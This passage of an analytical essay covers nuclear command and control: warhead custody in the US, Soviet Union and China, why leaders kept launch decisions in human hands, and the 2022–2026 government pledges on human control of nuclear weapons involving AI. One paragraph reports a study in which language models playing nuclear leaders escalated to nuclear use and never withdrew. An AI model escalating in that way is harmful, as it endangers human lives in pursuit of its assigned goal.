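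Even so, Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to automate retaliation. In 2021 an expert writing in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 in arguing against it. One article is weak evidence about a secret system, but as far as outsiders can tell, China is responding to the growing pressure for speed with better sensors and faster missiles.

### If submarines become easier to find

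China could reduce that pressure by sending more of its warheads to sea, but its six submarines, with 72 missiles in all, are not yet good enough. The earliest boats of the class were reportedly a hundred times as loud as the quietest American and Russian submarines, though newer boats are probably quieter. Western officials have said privately that the United States and its allies try to track them. In a war China would probably keep them in protected waters close to home, but from the South China Sea their missiles cannot reach the continental United States. On 8 March 2026 satellite pictures showed all six in port or at the shipyard.

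Better detection could put quieter fleets in the same position. In the example of 400 silos and 400 warheads at sea, if an enemy sank half of the submarines at the start of a war, 240 usable warheads would remain. The value of speed would rise from 360 to 560 warheads, but a country that needed 100 could still wait. It would have too few only if less than 15 percent of the submarine warheads survived, so the enemy would have to find almost every boat at about the same time. A large fleet can therefore lose some of its secrecy without much effect on the launch decision, but Britain has no such margin because it has only one submarine on patrol.

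The Russian Nuclear Forces Project judges that mobile land-based missiles are similarly losing their advantage of being hard to locate, a trend Soviet planners already understood in the 1980s. Silo missiles launched during an attack could then be more dependable than mobile missiles that rely on concealment, which would favour a faster launch decision.

A faster launch decision, whether by a person or a machine, would do little to protect submarines. Satellites can detect a missile attack on silos up to half an hour before it lands, but an enemy submarine can follow a missile submarine and sink it without setting off any alarm in the capital. American submarines also reportedly need about fifteen minutes to ready their missiles after an order. Leaders could order a launch as soon as they lost contact with a submarine, but submarines on patrol are silent most of the time, so losing contact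 would be very poor evidence of an attack. Quieter submarines, more of them at sea, or escorts would address the danger directly.

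## Who holds the warheads and the codes

Someone has to hold the weapons that can be kept back until after an attack, and political leaders have often been uneasy about who that should be. Many of them kept the warhead, the missile and the code in different places or with different people. Sending a code takes seconds, but fetching a warhead can take many hours, so leaders who stored warheads separately gave up a good deal of speed for control.

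Feaver (1992), in *Guarding the Guardians*, gave the two basic approaches their usual names. Under assertive control, political leaders make the decisions and keep tight physical control of the arsenal. Under delegative control, the officers who look after the weapons hold them and have some freedom to decide on their use. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, describes the trade-offs. Assertive control guards against accidents and unauthorised launches, but the force takes longer to get ready and an enemy may destroy it first. Delegative control makes the force ready sooner but leaves fewer obstacles to an officer launching a weapon.

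The difference matters most when forces lose contact with the capital. An assertive force then "fails safe", meaning that it can't fire, while a delegative force "fails deadly", because whoever has the weapons can still use them. Narang (2019) uses these terms in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*. He and Arceneaux both object that few states stay in one category. Soldiers have to fire the weapons, so every government must hand over the means at some point, and the useful question is when. Both writers call this handover delegation, although a crew can have the means to fire without the authority to do so.

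### The American coded lock

From 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held the United States' nuclear bombs. During the 1950s most of them passed to the armed services, and many went to Europe. In 1960 a congressional committee discovered that one eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine was effectively all that protected the weapons there from theft or misuse, as Tertrais recounts in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013). The discovery led to the permissive action link.

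A modern permissive action link is built into the warhead, arms it only on the right code, and allows only a few tries. Narang notes that a determined thief could still get round it eventually, so it delays misuse more than it prevents it. The link's great advantage was that soldiers abroad could keep complete weapons while Washington kept the code. The locks improved slowly. In the early 1980s about half of the American weapons in Europe still had old four-digit combination locks, and until the early 1990s American submarine commanders could technically launch without outside input.

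### The Soviet warhead stores

Soviet leaders kept warheads away from the troops for longer. Podvig describes four stages:

| Period | Who held the warheads for land-based missiles and bombers | What kept the troops from using them |
|---|---|---|
| First decade | The weapons industry | The weapons were in parts, and only specialists could assemble them |
| From 1958 | The 12th Main Directorate of the Defence Ministry | The warheads were in separate stores |
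| Later 1960s, for missiles in silos | The missile crews | Crews needed an order with the right code, but no device in the weapon enforced this |
| "Much later" | The missile crews | Blocking devices, and a launch system that stayed disconnected until the preliminary command |

The first Soviet long-range missiles were on combat duty without warheads. If an order had come, men from the 12th Main Directorate would have taken the warheads out of storage, driven them to an agreed point and fitted them to the missiles. Soviet bombers apparently never patrolled with nuclear weapons aboard. The navy was an exception, because a ship at sea can't collect warheads from storage on land. From the late 1950s, its crews took custody of nuclear torpedoes and missiles once they were on board.

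Silo missiles ended the separation for the most important land-based weapons, because the directorate's men installed the warhead and then handed the armed missile over to its crew. Warheads for shorter-range weapons stayed in storage. The directorate still looks after Russia's warheads.

Its units stood outside the ordinary chain of command. In 1964 the chief of staff of the Kyiv Military District reported that he lacked accurate data on the real names and locations of the units on his own territory. Saichuk quotes this report in *Soviet nuclear support troops* and explains that in peacetime the stores could issue warheads only on a written order from the chief of the General Staff. In late 1975 General Kulikov, who then held that post, visited a missile regiment and orally ordered the local store to deliver four warheads. The head of the store refused, came to the command post and insisted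 on speaking to Kulikov alone. Kulikov conceded that the man was right.

The system could be very slow. In 1976 the commander of an army in Belarus ordered six warheads for his missile brigade within four hours. Fourteen hours later, no vehicle had left the park. Most of the transporters had flat tyres, so poor maintenance was more to blame than the rules. But in a 1979 exercise, the delay came from keeping the warheads apart from the missiles. The warhead convoy and the missile brigade had to meet somewhere inconspicuous for secrecy, and both got lost on the way.

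### The KGB and the three briefcases

The KGB's documented role is limited. State security had a strong presence in the early bomb programme under Lavrenty Beria, but the CIA's *Cold War Atomic Intel* reports that purges after his fall in 1953 reduced it. Neither Podvig nor Saichuk says the KGB had custody of the warheads, though Saichuk does describe surveillance. During the 1976 alert, the army's counter-intelligence chief objected that the commander had taken people without clearance into the store, and threatened to report him. The commander put his signals chief beside the switchboard to stop anyone from calling Moscow until he had finished.

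The KGB had a much stronger hold on the leader, because it ran his bodyguard and his telephones. This mattered because of how the Soviet Union shared out the authorisation of a launch. From the 1980s there were three Cheget briefcases: one for the leader, one for the defence minister and one for the chief of the General Staff. Specialists disagree about how many of them a launch required:

- Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that permission takes codes from at least two.
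- Tertrais reports that most informed sources think any one of the three is enough.
- Nikolai Sokov, in the same volume, writes that the two military briefcases could order a launch only if a preliminary order had gone out and the leader had been out of contact for an extended period.
- Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, which describes the late 1990s, says that the General Staff held the codes and could launch with or without political permission.

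Podvig's account, in which the preliminary command cannot be given without the political leadership, is closest to Sokov's. All the accounts fit a system in which the rules called for political consent but the generals were nearest to the equipment.

In August 1991 a group of senior officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. On the afternoon of the 18th they cut the telephone lines to his holiday house, and he lost the use of his briefcase for about 73 hours. Sokov says this required only the head of the KGB, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. By his account, once the system registered that the president was out of contact, the two military briefcases became fully functional. On the morning of the 19th the plotters put nuclear forces on higher alert. A navigator later recalled that his air regiment near Khabarovsk loaded nuclear weapons for the first time in his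 memory, although the commander of the air force openly opposed the coup.

Sokov thinks it is unclear whether the plotters could have launched missiles without a warning of attack. The government removed the leaders' bodyguard from KGB control that September, and in December Boris Yeltsin put government communications under a separate agency.

### China's central store

Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution gave China's leaders an early scare over control of their nuclear weapons. In October 1966, a few months after it began, the newly created missile force fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across populated parts of the country. According to Mark Stokes, who wrote the chapter on China in Sokolski and Tertrais, some people considered the test unauthorised. The following February, soldiers killed 169 civilians while retaking a newspaper building in Qinghai, the province where China made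 and stored its warheads. Radicals led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities, and a regional commander threatened to seize the test site. In March the government imposed martial law on Qinghai and sent the army into the weapons factory. By 1969 it had begun moving the central warhead store to tunnels under the mountains of Shaanxi, in the interior.

A separate organisation, 22 Base, looks after the warheads. Until 1979 it belonged to a defence science commission, and the missile force had no control over the stockpile in peacetime. It then joined the missile force but stayed separate from the brigades that launch the missiles. It answers for the warheads directly to the Central Military Commission, not through the General Staff, so the leaders of the Communist Party control custody without going through much of the army.

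A warhead in the central store has to go through three steps before its missile is ready for a launch order:

1. A transport regiment takes it by rail or road to one of six missile bases, which normally hold only a small number of warheads.
2. It goes on from the base to a launch brigade.
3. Technicians join it to the missile.

The Washington Times (2026), citing a semi-official American military study, describes much the same system today. The organisation is now called Base 67 and has its headquarters in Baoji. The newspaper points out that the details would help anyone planning a pre-emptive strike on the stores. Stokes also mentions that the system reduced crews' skill. In 1991 analysts within the missile force complained that launch battalions had too little training with live warheads.

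China may have begun to relax this separation. About 34 of its warheads, or roughly one in eighteen, are estimated to be on missiles. According to Kristensen (2026), that estimate rests partly on two American claims. Intelligence reports describe some land-based missiles at heightened readiness during exercises, and officials have said privately that submarines on patrol might carry armed missiles. The missiles the Pentagon believes are in the new silos are weaker evidence, because a missile in a silo need not have a warhead. It would need one to launch on warning, though, and Soviet custody changed for a similar reason in the 1960s.

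### Why leaders kept the parts separate

Only specialists could assemble the first Soviet weapons, and early missiles could not stay at high readiness, so storing the warheads separately added little delay. Once Soviet leaders had missiles that could stand ready in a silo, they gave crews armed ones, well before they had devices to block an unauthorised launch. Their distrust of missile officers can't have been overwhelming, and they largely put readiness first when deciding who held the warheads.

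Fear of unauthorised use is clearer in the blocking devices and the preliminary command that came next. The American locks were also meant to prevent such use.

Governments showed the clearest distrust of particular officers when they were in trouble. During a generals' revolt in French Algeria in April 1961, a nuclear device was awaiting a test in the Sahara. An armed convoy escorted an empty truck to the test site as a decoy while the device travelled in an engineer's Citroën 2CV. A similar fear may explain the timing of China's move to Shaanxi, though Stokes says only that the Cultural Revolution may have been the reason. Planners may have picked the new site as early as 1958, and in 1969 China also feared a Soviet attack.

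### Would a machine be more obedient?

Leaders who would not trust their own officers with warheads also had reason not to trust an automatic trigger. Such a trigger can answer an attack in seconds only if the warhead is on the missile, the launch system is connected and the codes have been released in advance. Leaders held these things back. For most of China's nuclear history, an automatic trigger would have had almost no armed missiles to fire. In the Soviet Union, a trigger that was always on would have required leaders to leave the launch system connected in peacetime.

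Leaders' fears about their officers could also be an argument for automation. They feared disloyalty, panic and private judgement, and a machine has none of these. It can't join a coup or refuse a lawful order out of conscience. But nearly all the Soviet missile command centres rightly questioned a false order to go on alert in the mid-1970s, which a machine would not have done.

Soviet engineers made a version of this argument about their early-warning satellites. Ryabikhin writes that the original plan gave an operator a visual channel for judging the missile situation, alongside the automatic one. The chief designers later defended removing it, saying that highly qualified professionals had written and tested the algorithm, whereas an operator had less training and his emotional state affected his work. Stanislav Petrov's crew still had a visual channel in 1983, and it was one of their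 grounds for calling the alarm false.

Blair (1993), in *The logic of accidental nuclear war*, judged the Soviet command system generally more tightly controlled than the American one. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter and considered making it fully automatic. Distrust of officers may therefore have made automation more attractive.

But an automatic trigger fires when its conditions are met, whether or not the leader wants a launch. In August 1991 the plotters changed what the briefcases could do by cutting a telephone line. Loss of contact with the leadership was also a condition for a launch through Perimeter, and a KGB chief could cause that without firing a shot. Another condition was nuclear explosions, which he could not have faked so easily.

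A leader who automated the launch decision would still have to trust people. Feaver's chapter for Sokolski and Tertrais sets out the pessimists' view that technical devices are only as effective as the procedures around them, and the procedures only as reliable as the people who follow them. The leader would rely on the few technicians who install, test and repair the trigger instead of on many launch crews. That might be an improvement, but a disloyal technician could do far more damage than a disloyal crew.

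Leaders trusted machines to prevent launches, as the coded locks show. This was consistent with refusing automatic triggers, because a lock that jams leaves one weapon useless, whereas a trigger that goes off by mistake could start a nuclear war.

Pakistan is under more pressure than most nuclear powers. It keeps its weapons under tight control in peacetime, but Narang expects that early in a war with India it would mount warheads on its short-range missiles and give the crews the means to fire them. Its commanders fear losing contact with those crews. A machine that reliably follows instructions should be most attractive in that situation, but in Narang's account the commanders would still rely on soldiers.

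## What governments have promised about AI and nuclear launch

Seven nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. In January 2021 an American commission on AI recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Governments began making such promises in 2022, but mostly in vaguer or more complicated words. The exact wording determines how much they may still hand over to machines.

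### The commitments

The quotations below come from a collection of official texts by the Arms Control Association.

| Date | Who | Form | Central wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Defence AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Joint working paper | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
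| October 2022 | United States | Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop", covering "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| September 2024 | More than 60 states | Seoul Blueprint for Action | The wording of the joint paper |
| November 2024 | United States, China | Statement by both presidents | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
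| Fiscal year 2025 | US Congress | Defence act, section 1638 | AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" |
| November 2025 | China | Arms-control white paper | It is essential that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
| February 2026 | India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
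| 2026 | United States | Report to the treaty review | A human "in the loop", "in all cases", for informing and executing the president's decisions |
| 2026 | Russia | Report to the treaty review | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) |
| 2026 | France | Report to the treaty review | Refers back to the joint paper |

The three allies wrote their joint paper for the 2022 conference reviewing the Nonproliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) note in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the allies also endorsed procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". This passage does not mention AI, but it addresses the pressure for speed more directly than any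 promise about who makes the launch decision.

The United States had trouble getting other countries to adopt the wording. In February 2023 it put the same sentence into a draft declaration on military AI, but removed it before launching the declaration that November because talks with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". In May 2024 an American official urged China and Russia to match the three allies' commitment. That September a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI adopted the non-binding Blueprint for Action. France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States endorsed it, while China attended the summit but did not endorse the document.

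On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had reportedly resisted any talks on nuclear arms for months before the meeting, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. China's foreign ministry also published the affirmation, so the American account is not the only source for it.

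China's 2025 white paper is less specific, since the sentence quoted above does not single out nuclear weapons. In a comment to the United Nations, Russia called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint", but it opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them clearly. Pakistan used the term "meaningful human control" in its own comment and urged every nuclear-weapon state to accept the principle. The Arms Control Association lists no commitment by Israel or North Korea.

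### Votes at the United Nations

In 2024 the UN General Assembly took up a resolution on military AI in general. In committee, 165 countries voted for it, North Korea and Russia voted against it, and 6 countries abstained, according to the United Nations. The United States voted for the resolution, but a year later it voted against a similar text, which passed by 167 to 5. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

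On the same day, 1 December 2025, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025) demands human control and oversight over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to tell others voluntarily how they carry out those policies.

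The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. No nuclear-weapon state voted in favour, according to the Singapore research institute RSIS (2026).

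The United States, Britain and France voted against a resolution that quoted with approval their own promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. They could do so without contradicting themselves because the resolution goes further than those promises. It covers the whole command system, asks governments to publish how they apply the principle of human control, and treats that control as a stopgap until nuclear weapons are eliminated. But the vote shows that the nuclear powers were unwilling to let other countries define what the principle requires, even though they were willing to state it in their own words.

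Similarly, at the treaty review in New York in spring 2026, the American, Russian and French reports all affirmed human control, but the conference could not put it into a common text. Rauf (2026) reports in *The Bomb Wins Again* that Russia alone had opposed a passage on AI in nuclear command in earlier drafts, and that the final draft left it out. The passage would not have become an agreed commitment anyway, because the conference ended on 22 May without an outcome document, largely over a dispute between the United States and Iran. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about much else but worked together to remove passages that would have committed them to more specific steps on their arsenals.

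In June, diplomats met in Geneva for an informal exchange on military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls it the first UN gathering on the subject. The Assembly's resolution put AI in nuclear command on the agenda of its 2026 session.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. On November 20, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal 2026) quotes him more fully. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

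The first formula covers a drone choosing a target, while the second may not. Neither mentions nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike is a major military action. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since a person can be involved in a decision that someone or something else makes. A treasury secretary's interview remarks are a poor basis for settling these points. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

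Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also agreed in Shenzhen to pursue dialogue on nuclear risks, according to China's foreign ministry (EconoTimes, *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen*, 2026). They could use that dialogue to discuss AI in nuclear command. But in the same week, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

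### Three hard cases

The two most important statements are the sentence that Biden and Xi affirmed and the longer one in the allies' joint paper. The first covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The second also covers the actions that lead up to that decision ("informing") and carry it out ("executing"), so the difference matters when a machine does part of that work.

| What the machine does | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | "All actions critical to informing and executing" the decision |
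|---|---|---|
| Filters warning data | Allowed | Allowed only with human control and involvement, if the filtering is "critical" |
| Ranks strike options | Allowed, if a person chooses | Allowed only if people control the ranking |
| Fires by itself after a leader has switched it on | Arguable | Forbidden on the natural reading |

Suppose a program filters warning data, discarding nine radar tracks in ten before any officer sees them. The shorter wording permits this, because a leader still decides whether to launch. The longer wording requires someone to control the filtering, at least if it is critical to informing the president, and it surely is when he has ten minutes to decide. But it's unclear what that person must do. An officer who approves the finished report is involved, but he cannot notice a missile that the program has removed. A stricter reading would require that officers also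 have the raw sensor data, which the American command posts had when they rejected the false alarms of 1980.

The American phrase "in the loop" does not help here, because the Pentagon's definition concerns the authorising of targets, not the filtering of data.

The United States already uses AI for analysis at Strategic Command, whose commander said in March 2026 that it was "now integral" to the mission. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, also quotes the commander's reference to the "analysis and interpretation of vast data streams". The commander did not say whether those streams include missile warnings.

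If a program ranked strike options, a president who always took the top one would still satisfy the shorter wording. The longer wording also covers the ranking, because it informs the decision. To control the ranking, planners would have to set the criteria, check the result and be able to change the order. Checking takes up some of the time the program was meant to save, and automation bias makes people less likely to object. A government could then comply on paper by having a planner approve a list he had no time to read. The allies' passage about giving leaders sufficient time would be a better safeguard here than their promise of human involvement.

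A president might switch on an automatic trigger during a crisis. If an hour later it detected nuclear explosions, lost contact with the capital and ordered a launch, his government could claim to have kept to Biden and Xi's shorter wording, because a human made the decision by switching it on. The objection to Lowther and McGiffin's system would also apply, because the president chose only the conditions for a launch. Biden and Xi did not say when the human decision has to take place, so their wording allows both arguments.

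The allies' wording makes that defence much harder, because confirming the explosions and sending the order are both critical actions and no person takes part in either. A government could claim to have kept the promise only by counting the programming as human involvement. Since people program every machine, that reading would allow any automated system.

Britain's phrase "at all times" also seems to exclude such a trigger, but the letters of last resort complicate this. If a prime minister's letter still counts as political control after his death, settings he had chosen for a machine could count too. The letter differs because a submarine commander, who is human though not a politician, has to judge that the moment has come.

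Congress mainly protected the steps that follow a president's decision to launch. If a machine sent the order and crews turned their keys, the execution would still involve positive human actions, even though the president had made no decision. The provision is also about AI, and a trigger made of seismic sensors and simple switches, which would have been enough to automate Perimeter, contains none. Of all the texts, the UN resolution most directly addresses a launch ordered by a machine, because a system that orders a launch by itself has autonomously initiated the decision.

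The American report of 2026 may be slightly weaker than the 2022 posture review. It no longer refers to "all actions critical to" informing the president, so one person somewhere in the process might now be enough to meet the commitment. But it adds "in all cases", and the change may only be editorial.

The American texts are also the only ones listed that cover ending nuclear use as well as starting it. Read literally, they would bar a machine from calling off a strike without human involvement, even though a mistaken cancellation would be far less dangerous than a mistaken launch.

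All the promises still allow some dangerous practices. Predelegating launch authority to a general keeps the decision with a human, so it is compatible with them, except perhaps with the British emphasis on political control. Launching on sensor data alone, which Russian doctrine allows, is also compatible with the promises.

### Definitions, verification and sanctions

In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussions among the major nuclear states on how to put the principle into practice. Su and colleagues want governments to go beyond the phrase "human in the loop" by specifying how much human control they require and setting red lines for how much AI they will integrate and what type. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for operational safeguards to make the broad political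 principle concrete.

Russia's complaint about undefined terms is fair, but it would be more convincing if Russia had proposed definitions that others could test.

Even a precise promise would be hard to verify. Satellites can photograph a silo, but they may not show whether the launch system waits for an officer, because that may depend on a few lines of code or a switch. Inspectors would have to examine one of the most secret systems a state owns, and what they learned could help an enemy plan a decapitation strike. A state could also show inspectors a version that requires a human decision and change it the next day.

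None of the commitments provides for a penalty. Most are political statements that a government can withdraw or reinterpret. The American provision is in a statute, but it is a statement of policy that uses the verb "should", and Congress can amend it. The General Assembly's resolution uses the word "demands", but the Assembly can't compel a nuclear power to comply. Sanctions would come too late if a violation became known only when missiles took off. They could work only if they applied to something visible earlier, such as a refusal to publish a policy, and even publication is voluntary under the resolution.

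### Whether the promises matter

A sceptic could argue that governments gave up nothing by making these promises, because none of them wanted to automate the launch. Lieutenant General Shanahan had rejected an American dead hand in 2019, three years before the joint paper, and the Soviet leadership had apparently declined a fully automatic trigger in the 1980s. No government is known to have dismantled or cancelled anything because of a promise. North Korea, the only country whose law mentions automatic launch, is one of the two states with no commitment on the Arms Control Association's list. When other countries asked for published policies and an explanation of how they worked, the nuclear powers voted no or abstained. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* likewise describes the resolution as limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

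The dates support the sceptics too. Promises made from 2022 onwards cannot explain why leaders kept the launch decision during the previous six decades.

A promise can still be useful if it gives a rival new information. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) calls the Biden–Xi statement helpful because it reduced concern that major nuclear powers might consider automation. Such concern could itself lead a state to automate. Lowther had argued that the United States might have to automate because Russia and China would, and a believable statement from Beijing weakens that argument even if China never had such plans. But a planner who distrusts China enough to expect it to automate launch decisions will probably distrust the statement too.

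Governments also seem to think the wording of these promises matters, since they have argued over it. The United States dropped its nuclear sentence in 2023 after talking to allies, China did not endorse the Seoul text but accepted a shorter one, and Russia reportedly resisted even a paragraph in a conference document. This does not prove that any of them wanted to automate the launch decision. They may have disliked the forum or feared being drawn into wider limits on their arsenals.

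The American commitment has outlasted a change of president. The Trump administration opposed both UN resolutions on military AI in 2025 but restated the human role in nuclear decisions the following May. Officials who want to stop a particular project can now cite a law and two administrations' policies. According to RSIS, the UN resolution has given states a place to keep discussing human control, despite the opposition to it.

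The sceptics are mostly right about the launch order itself, because the nuclear powers that have made promises show little sign of wanting a machine that orders a launch. But their armed forces do want AI for warning and planning. If the allies took the word "informing" in their promise seriously, they would sometimes have to reject a faster or more accurate program because officers could not check its work in the time available. No government has publicly cited its promise as the reason for rejecting such a program.

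## Unreliable sensors, principle or self-interest: the explanations compared

If the recent promises came too late to explain why leaders kept the launch decision, the explanation must lie elsewhere. There are five main candidates:

- **Unreliable sensors.** A machine would sooner or later have answered a false alarm with real missiles.
- **Principle.** Leaders believed that a human being must make such a decision.
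- **Power.** Leaders did not want to give up control.
- **Substitutes.** Submarines, hardened silos and spare commanders removed most of the need for speed.
- **No test.** No nuclear war ever punished a slow state, so planners could only guess what slowness would cost.

A simple comparison shows how these fit together. For a planner who wants only to avoid nuclear war, an automatic trigger is worth having if

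nuclear wars it deters > nuclear wars it starts by mistake

A trigger passes the test only if it is more likely to prevent an attack than to misfire. Bad sensors make misfires more likely. Submarines and spare commanders reduce the benefit of a trigger, because they already deter most of the attacks it might have deterred. Nobody can measure that benefit, since there has been no nuclear war. The test is also hard to pass. If the chance of an attack is one in a thousand each year, the figure used earlier for illustration, even a trigger that deterred every attack would have to misfire less than once in a thousand years. Principle and self-interest are reasons to refuse even a trigger that passes.

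### Sensors that officers distrusted

Bad sensors are the easiest explanation to document. Nixon's staff cited false reports in 1969 when they argued against firing on warning, and William Odom cited weak sensors in 1979. Soviet equipment was no better. In March 1979 it processed an American missile trajectory used for calibration as if it were real. Podvig doubts that an alarm from such a system would have led Soviet leaders to take any irreversible step towards a launch.

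But unreliable warning sensors are a reason only against letting a machine fire before the warheads land. A machine that retaliates can wait until it detects nuclear explosions, whose combined light, ground shock and radiation are much harder to mistake for something else than a patch of heat seen from space. Sensor errors therefore don't explain why the Soviets refused to make Perimeter fully automatic, but a broader fear of accidents could. One accidental warhead explosion could have set off Perimeter's sensors, and better sensors would not have helped, because the readings would have been correct.

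### The moral case and the nuclear taboo

Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, expect AI to be useful in many parts of nuclear deterrence but want "accountable humans" to make the moral judgement about using the weapons. Responsibility alone is a weak argument for this, because a leader who switches on an automatic trigger is responsible for what it does. A better argument is that a person can decide not to retaliate when retaliation would serve no purpose. Once an attack has landed, deterrence has failed, and retaliation may kill millions of people without saving anyone, but an automatic trigger would still fire. Someone who cares only about deterrence would see the possibility of human refusal as a defect, since an enemy might gamble on it.

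A declaration by Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, calls for human control because AI is fallible, and for at least two people in any decision to use nuclear weapons because people are fallible too. This case would weaken if machines became clearly more reliable than people, but the argument about holding back would not.

Political scientists have a related idea, the nuclear taboo. Nina Tannenwald defined it in 1999 as "a de facto prohibition against the use of nuclear weapons", which rests on the expectation of terrible consequences for anyone who breaks it. The taboo may help explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Other scholars think there is only a weaker "tradition" of non-use, and some doubt that even this restrains people much.

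The taboo is against using nuclear weapons, whoever makes the decision, so it does not forbid a machine to retaliate. It still bears on the launch decision because it works through people's reluctance, which a machine has only if its designers build it in. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises; newer models have since overtaken all three. The taboo did not stop them from escalating to nuclear use, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

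People's reluctance has limits too. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which even opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected deaths of American troops rose. In an experiment described in Herzog's *Atomic Responsiveness* (2025), high public support for a strike made British parliamentarians and American and British officials more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none.

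The best evidence that principle kept machines out of the launch decision is that officials in the declassified papers did not mention automation, even to reject it. Paul Nitze, for example, left it out when he listed the ways to deal with vulnerable missiles in 1970. Officials may have omitted it because they found it unthinkable. They may also have thought it too dangerous to be worth writing down, in which case the omission is equally good evidence that they feared accidents.

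War games suggest that the principle might not survive much pressure. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* cites Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs games about nuclear crises. In many games, players who worried that their command system would collapse wanted an algorithm to take over the launch decision. The games are short and stressful, and the players seldom spelled out how the automation would work, but they wanted it in just the situation that the argument from rivalry describes.

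### Leaders who want to keep their options

In nearly every nuclear state, the head of state alone has the authority to order a strike, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making Individual versus Group Process*, although India and Pakistan formally leave the decision to committees. People who have risen to that position seldom give up its powers. AI Frontiers predicts that political leaders will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons, even if the technology advances and the laws change.

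Leaders may also have a better motive than love of power. In *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) argues that states avoid committing themselves irrevocably to war because they want to be able to back out of a war they would regret. He thinks this helps to explain why crises almost never escalate into wars that nobody intended. A computer that carries out a nuclear threat is perhaps the most extreme such commitment, so on his theory leaders should be especially keen to avoid it. In *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, Reiter (2025) adds that leaders mad enough to accept a catastrophic war do not come to power. If he is right, politics within states selects against the people most likely to hand a launch to a machine, even if rivalry between states favours doing so.

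Self-interest does not easily explain why leaders kept the launch decision in human hands, because a system that launched only after a leader's death would take almost no power from him. A leader who cared only about his own power could have automated retaliation for that case and kept every other decision. An autocrat might even prefer a machine, since a general with authority to launch could also turn on him.

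### Substitutes and the missing war

Britain is the clearest case for substitutes, because its submarine on patrol gains almost nothing from a fast decision. The value-of-speed formula gives the same result for any force that expects to survive. But a machine that launched missiles on warning would have kept them from being destroyed in their silos much more cheaply than hardening the silos or building more missiles. Robert McNamara reportedly preferred 10,000 Minuteman missiles to a policy of launching on warning, even with the president deciding. Substitutes explain how governments managed without the machine but not why they wanted to, since those that paid for the alternatives must already have had some reason to avoid a hasty launch.

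The absence of a nuclear war explains why nothing forced the nuclear powers to change their minds about keeping the launch decision in human hands. The objection is that they built warning satellites, missiles that could launch within a minute and command rockets only because they expected a war, so it is unclear why they stopped short of automating the launch order.

Experience may have kept the launch decision in human hands. False alarms kept happening, while the danger of responding too slowly stayed hypothetical, so every real event that officers could learn from was a reason not to let a machine fire.

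### What automation might have gained

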